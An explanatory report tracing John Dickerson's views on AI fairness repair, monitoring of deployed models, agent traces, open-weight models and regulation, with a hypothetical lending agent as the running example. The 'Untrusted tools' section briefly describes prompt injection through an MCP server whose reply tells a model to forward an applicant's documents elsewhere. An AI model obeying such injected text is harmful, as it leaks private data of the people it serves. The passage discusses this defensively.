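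Some companies can't easily change a threshold, perhaps because policy fixes it or because several departments use the same scores with different cut-offs. Arthur released "downstream fairness" for these companies, which changes the scores instead of the threshold. The method comes from *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, 2022), which Dickerson co-wrote.

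The method begins with an applicant's rank within their own group. If two groups are equal in size, and the middle applicant scores 0.50 in group B and 0.60 in group A, the "fully repaired" score for both is the average, 0.55. Repairing everybody's score would give the groups the same distribution of scores, and so demographic parity at any threshold. A company that wants equal opportunity instead can move each score only part of the way. If it moves them 73% of the way, the two applicants end up with about 0.54 and 0.56. The software searches for the percentage that minimizes the gap in true positive rates, averaged over all thresholds.

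Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The average gap in true positive rates between racial groups fell from 21.9 percentage points to 2.5, and the largest gap at any threshold fell from 43 points to 6.8. The model became slightly worse at ranking people, as the chance that it would score a random high earner above a random low earner fell from 83.4% to 81.6%. In another test, which aimed for equalized odds between men and women, the method made almost no difference, lowering the average disparity from 0.035 to 0.032.

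In its post, Arthur promises fairness with the least possible loss of accuracy, but the proof covers only demographic parity and is based on how far the new scores move from the old ones, not how well they predict actual outcomes.

The method also shares the main drawback of separate thresholds, which is that the lender has to know an applicant's group before it decides, which lending law prohibits. The method keeps everyone in a group in the same order, so a single cut-off for the new scores has the same effect as a different cut-off for each group's old scores. Researchers from the lender Discover worked on this problem in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks, Miroshnikov and Kotsiopoulos, 2025), where they proposed a way to adjust models after training that they called "demographically blind".

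The adjustments can go out of date too. Arthur's software calculates them from the training data or a similar sample, so if the applicants change, the lender may need to calculate them again.

### Independent evidence on monitoring

Dickerson's employer, Arthur, sold a remedy for the problem he described, so his claims need independent support. When he appeared on the VentureFizz podcast as Arthur's chief scientist, the company had just raised $42 million. The summary of VentureFizz's *Episode 275* compares Arthur's product to software that watches a computer network for faults. Alexander, who was also selling the product by the time she spoke to Chivot, said she had seen the need for monitoring while leading machine learning teams at Capital One, where checking the data was often slow manual work.

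The best independent test is a medical study by Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

All three models became less accurate, as Dickerson would have predicted. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for black patients than for white patients, and the gap in accuracy between men and women grew in all three models. Other gaps stayed stable, and one narrowed because the model had got worse for men, which shows why a lender or hospital shouldn't look at the gap alone.

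Davis and colleagues also tested software that compared a model's predicted risks with outcomes across all patients and automatically recalibrated the model when the match deteriorated. Over ten years it updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates improved the pneumonia model for both black and white patients but didn't close the gap that had opened between them. For the readmission model, they brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to about its original size. Group B's lender also risks leaving a gap between groups if it retrains a model to improve overall accuracy and doesn't check each group afterwards.

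The study was limited to running the models on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions. Even with so many operations, the researchers had too few patients from other racial groups to track them every quarter. They also cite a deployed model that warned hospital staff about sepsis. When the pandemic changed the mix of patients, its alerts rose by 43% and the hospital temporarily disabled it.

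So there is good evidence that models need monitoring, but much less that any particular product does it well. Davis and colleagues used software that anyone can download. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but few established methods or standards. They focused mostly on newer generative systems but considered their findings relevant to other kinds of machine learning. Their co-author Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey had been a research fellow at Arthur.

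One workshop participant asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed and added, "Has anyone assessed them?" Another said it was unclear what a company should do after detecting something unusual.

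## Language models, agents and open source, 2023 to 2026

A lender can eventually check a model's score against a repayment record, but a language model's output often has no single right answer to check against. Datta and Dickerson (2023) addressed this problem in *Who's Thinking?* a few months after ChatGPT appeared, while both worked at Arthur. They thought researchers were testing the text models produce and neglecting what people do with it.

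Datta and Dickerson drew on explainability research, where researchers had already found that a plausible output doesn't always help its user. For example, clinicians working with an AI system made more mistakes than usual when the system was wrong. Datta and Dickerson wanted similar studies of how people think language models work, whether the models help with a real task, and how closely people check the results. They wrote that someone might read one generated email carefully before sending it, and asked what would happen if a model wrote every email.

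One remedy they suggested was "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see the system's output. A loan officer, for example, might have to write down an opinion of an application before reading the model's summary. In one comparison they cited, a small task of this kind led to the best performance.

The paper calls for research and reports no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence is dated, such as a user study in which an early version of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, didn't necessarily make programmers faster or more successful. Coding models have improved a great deal since then. The worry about attention is more relevant now, because people have less reason to check a model that is usually right.

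Arthur Bench, an open-source tool that Arthur released in August 2023, took a narrower approach. It let a company compare language models and prompts on its own data. SiliconANGLE's *Arthur launches open-source tool to help companies make data-driven decisions about LLMs* (2023) also describes a companion project that tested how often models made things up and how often they declined to give opinions. The article quotes Adam Wenchel, Arthur's chief executive, and doesn't mention Dickerson. Testing on a company's own data is more realistic than testing on an academic benchmark, but it still measures the outputs and leaves out the people who use them.

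### From predictable code to teams of agents

By October 2025, language models could search the web and use other software. On the Stack Overflow podcast that month, Dickerson called a model with such tools a "system" and kept "agent" for one that works in several steps. In a multi-agent system, one agent might assign work to others that browse the web, write code or send email.

Dickerson described a scale that runs from ordinary code to these multi-agent systems. Ordinary code does the same thing every time but does only what a programmer has spelled out. A model trained once and run repeatedly is a little further along. Multi-agent systems are the most powerful and the most "stochastic", meaning that chance affects what they do. He wanted each customer to find the point on the scale where the system can do the job without "going off the rails".

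If two solutions gave equally good results, Dickerson would choose the one he could trace line by line and hand to a company's risk and compliance staff. But he admitted that the predictable solution is often hard to build. He said agents could now get "98% of the way there very quickly", and that the hard part was understanding the other 2%.

He was speaking loosely, but a similar figure shows why long tasks are risky. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete a 10-step task without error 82% of the time and a 20-step task 67% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better.

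The scale also combines repeatability and traceability, which don't always go together. A complex lending model may give the same applicant the same score every time, even though nobody can follow line by line how it calculates that score. An agent may leave a full record of what it did but act differently on each run. Compliance staff need to know which property a system has, because a repeatable system can make the same mistake every time for reasons nobody understands.

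### What an auditor can learn from a trace

An agent's trace is the record of its steps, tool calls and outputs. Dickerson called traces the "digital exhaust" of agents. He said that there was no good standard for them and that one would become very important. Without one, a company that uses agents from three suppliers may have to read traces in three formats.

Suppose the hypothetical lender uses an agent to check applications before a model scores them. The agent can send each application to the model or refer it to a loan officer. One trace might look like this.

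| Step | Operation | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start agent | "Loan checker", version 2.1 |
| 2 | Call language model | 1,850 tokens in, 60 out; 2 seconds |
| 3 | Fetch credit report | Success; 1 second |
| 4 | Look up payroll record | Error: timeout; 10 seconds |
| 5 | Call language model | 2,600 tokens in, 85 out; 3 seconds |
| 6 | Refer to loan officer | Success; 1 second |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An auditor can see that the payroll lookup failed and that the agent then referred the application without trying again. If the same thing happened in hundreds of traces, the lender would know to fix the payroll connection.

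The auditor can't tell why the agent referred this application. The reason may have been the missing payroll record or something in the credit report. "Success" at step 3 means only that the tool returned something, which could have been another person's report.

Recording the text as well would help, because the auditor might then find that the model wrote "income not verified" at step 5. But that sentence is another output of the model and may not describe what caused the decision. In 2023, Datta and Dickerson made the related point that, for all but the simplest models, there is no exactly correct explanation to check others against.

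A better test would run the same application 50 times with the payroll lookup working and 50 times with it timing out. If the agent referred the application 4 times in the first set and 47 in the second, the timeout would be the likely cause. The lender has to repeat the runs because one changed result could be chance.

### Trace standards in 2026

Dickerson's complaint was fair in 2025, although work on a standard had begun. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, formed a group for generative AI in April 2024. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, the group first covered single calls to language models and later added agents and their tools. Mozilla.ai was already building on this work. Its documentation page *Tracing* says its any-agent software produces traces in OpenTelemetry's format whichever agent framework a developer chooses.

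The invented trace uses the kinds of detail listed in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, such as the agent's version, the number of tokens and the type of error. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry still labelled the document "Development", so its field names could change. Recording messages is optional, which makes sense for a lender whose messages contain people's incomes and debts. But a company can follow the convention and still keep too little for an auditor to reconstruct a decision.

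Other formats remain in use. Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking* names OpenInference, which is older than OpenTelemetry's convention for generative AI, and OpenLLMetry, which extends OpenTelemetry. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI traffic, describes moving traces between products as "directional, not automatic". It also notes that OpenTelemetry's convention can record an evaluator's score but doesn't do the evaluation. Dickerson had asked for standards for both evaluation and traces, so a common trace format meets only part of his request.

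### Untrusted tools

An agent also depends on tools that other people run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released, gives models a common way to connect to these tools. An MCP server might offer access to email or to the payroll records in the example. In August 2025 Dickerson told SiliconANGLE that when you choose from a public list of these servers, you have "no idea if you can trust them".

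A bad server can return false data, and it can also manipulate a language model through prompt injection. The model reads the server's reply as text, so an attacker can put instructions in it, such as an order to forward the applicant's documents elsewhere. A trace might show the forwarding, but only after the documents had been sent.

In the same week, Mozilla.ai also released a product in this area, mcpd, which SiliconANGLE describes as a curated registry of servers. Curation reduces the number of unknown servers, but someone has to recheck the approved ones whenever their operators change them.

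### Open weights and open source

Dickerson wanted people to be able to inspect the models as well as the agents' actions. On the podcast he distinguished open-weight models from open-source ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. His examples were Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and China's DeepSeek. He called a model open source only if its developer also published the training code, the evaluation results and an account of how it gathered and filtered the data. He cited the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle as a developer that does this.

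Dickerson would prefer that developers release everything, but he would "much rather" have an open-weight model than nothing. His reasons were partly practical, since companies can modify an open-weight model and avoid depending on one supplier. Mozilla.ai was working with OpenMRS, a medical-records project that covers about 22 million patients, mostly in developing countries. Some clinics have only an old computer or phone, so they need a small model that runs on the device. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model may behave differently, so clinics should test that version.

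His political argument for open source was that a closed model can leave things out. The podcast's host had seen models make bits of history "disappear". Dickerson agreed that a developer could do this by removing material from the training data or by steering the model away from it afterwards. He didn't object to all steering, since a company might reasonably want its internal chatbot to reflect its own culture.

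The argument supports full open source better than open weights, because an open-weight model can also leave things out. This table shows what an auditor could check in each case.

| Question | Closed model | Open weights | Full open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer change if only the applicant's sex changes? | Yes, by testing | Yes, by testing | Yes, by testing |
| Can the auditor repeat the test on the same model years later? | Only if the supplier keeps it | Yes | Yes |
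| Did the model lose a topic in the last stage of training? | No | Only with an earlier version | Yes, with earlier versions or by retraining |
| Did the developer filter the topic out of the data? | No | Usually not | Yes, if the records are complete |

The third row matters because, as Dickerson mentioned, some developers publish snapshots of a model from before and after the last stage of training. An auditor can ask both versions about the same event. If only the earlier one answers properly, the developer's later training probably caused the omission. If neither does, the topic may have been missing from the data or the model may have failed to learn it, and an auditor can seldom tell which from the weights alone.

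Access to a model's weights also lets researchers study its internal calculations and run it without the supplier's filters. But full disclosure does not guarantee a thorough audit, since few organisations could afford to retrain a large model to check its developer's account. The terms are also still in dispute, and in August 2026 Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* asked what "meaningful openness" requires.

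Dickerson also argued that large open models matter for building small ones. He expected multi-agent systems to use more small models, each trained for a narrow job. Developers often make these by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. Without a large open model, developers would have to use a closed one, whose terms might forbid distillation and whose omissions the small model could inherit.

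His evidence that businesses prefer open source was weaker. Quoting from memory, he said a 2025 report by the security company Wiz had found that eight of the ten AI technologies its customers used most were open source or close to it. His examples included PyTorch and LangChain, tools for building AI software. A company can use either with a closed model, and he said about two thirds of the systems in the report used OpenAI's software kit.

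### The encryption analogy

Anyone can download an open model, including people who want to do harm. Dickerson compared this with encryption, which helps criminals hide but protects everyone else. If he had to choose, he would allow encryption rather than forbid it, and he thought much the same argument applied to open models. He accepted that an enemy state might build "something bad" on an open model.

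The comparison with encryption works in one respect, since a ban on either would take a useful tool from many people to keep it from a few. It works less well for what the tools do, because encryption mainly keeps information private, whereas a capable model can help someone do things they otherwise couldn't, such as write an attack on a computer system. How much that matters depends on the model, so approving one release doesn't commit anyone to approving the next. A developer can also delay a release or test for dangerous abilities first, which makes the choice less stark than Dickerson's "zero or one".

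Developers also can't recall released weights or add safeguards to downloaded copies when a danger appears, while the supplier of a closed model can withdraw or change it. Dickerson said that a model already on the internet is "not going away", though he was discussing whether a government could ban open models. That permanence also protects users whose supplier might cut them off, and it lets auditors repeat old tests. Whether these benefits outweigh the risk depends on how much harm a model could do, and Dickerson offered no way to measure that.

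Dickerson also worried about countries that are left out. He opposed letting one country control the technology, but he doubted that most governments could pay for a leading model of their own. Open weights would only partly help them, because they would still need chips to run the models, and another country could block the supply.

### Regulation and the 2023 threshold

Dickerson thought governments could regulate too soon or too late. In his view, early rules prevent people from trying different approaches and perhaps finding a better one, but without rules "there are bad things that happen too". He expected regulation to be necessary "when the time is right", but didn't say how anyone would recognise that time. He also discussed the transparency of deployed models and the effect of regulation on open source in *The world of open-source AI (with Mozilla.ai's John Dickerson)*, a podcast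 from the software news site SD Times. Its description lists these topics but not what he said about them.

On the Stack Overflow podcast he gave President Biden's 2023 executive order as an example of a rule that would date quickly. He recalled a limit of "10 to the 26 parameters", then wondered if the unit was "flops". The figure was 10²⁶ operations, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Parameters are the learned numbers inside it. A common rule of thumb relates the two:

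training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The order required developers of larger models to report to the government, but didn't forbid such models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

His slip doesn't affect his main point, that such numbers "are not going to age well". In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a large one and may gain some of its abilities with far less computing, so a fixed threshold could miss the small model.

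### Making open models easy to use

In the abstract of his 2026 AI Council talk, *Do the Boring Stuff to Make Open Source AI Win*, Dickerson proposed that open-source developers worry less about matching the best closed models and more about ease of use. He wanted better interfaces, less jargon, and products that people could find in an app store. He said that 99% of uses don't need the newest and largest models.

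Mozilla had reached a similar diagnosis in its strategy for the year, *Owners, not renters*. It conceded that closed systems are winning because they are easier and let a developer have a working prototype within minutes.

The abstract gives no source for the 99%. In July 2026 Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, gave a lower figure for a different measure. According to TWiT's *The Future of Open Source AI*, he said open models had nearly matched closed ones in around 80% of typical uses, while the best closed models kept an advantage in long or highly technical tasks. Both figures could be right, because an open model can be good enough for a job without being as good as a closed one. Neither figure measures the value of the remaining uses, which might be the ones a business would pay most for.

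Ease of use is also in tension with a concern Dickerson raised in 2023. He and Datta feared that people would accept a model's work without thinking, much as they tick a box to accept terms that nobody reads. Mozilla.ai's Octonous asks the user to approve each action, which could force them to think first. But someone who approves 40 routine actions a day may soon click the button without thinking.

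### The forecast about returns

Dickerson told TechTarget that companies had frozen their technology budgets for 2023 just before ChatGPT appeared, then found extra money for AI because executives were excited by it. He said they began asking about returns in 2024, when they deployed their AI projects, and predicted that they would ask the same about agents in 2026. He thought that measurement was lagging behind and that the returns would show up within a year or two.

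Dickerson gave no figures for either prediction. A survey of buyers could show whether companies were questioning the returns on agents in 2026, but only measuring results could show whether the returns had arrived. A company that counts lines of code, for example, could overestimate its gains if little of the code reaches a product that people use.

The time spent checking agents' work could also limit the returns. Dickerson had described on the podcast how volunteers who maintain open-source software wake up to 100 proposed changes, each of which took someone 30 seconds to generate and would take an hour to review.

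### Fairness in the later appearances

Fairness between groups, which was central to Dickerson's 2019 report, gets little attention after 2023. *Who's Thinking?* briefly describes testing whether a model behaves differently when "he" becomes "she" in a sentence about a hospital worker. Dickerson doesn't raise group fairness on the Stack Overflow podcast or in the SiliconANGLE and TechTarget interviews. The AI Council page mentions bias detection only in his biography, as something Arthur sells. When he talked about unequal treatment in 2025, he meant countries without chips and clinics without good computers.

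His new job and his interviewers' questions may explain the change. Another possible reason is that, according to AI Engineer's summary of his views, evaluation sells when it is tied to financial exposure, compliance or security. US lenders' legal exposure over disparate impact shrank in 2026, so a supplier following this logic would have less reason to offer them fairness tests.

Agents make such tests harder to design. Suppose the lender's loan checker refers 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% in group B to an officer, and after the officers' decisions, 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group get a loan. The outcome satisfies equal opportunity, but creditworthy applicants in group B were twice as likely to have to wait for an officer. The lender could detect this difference from the traces, but only if it could match each trace to the applicant's group, which the example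 trace does not record.
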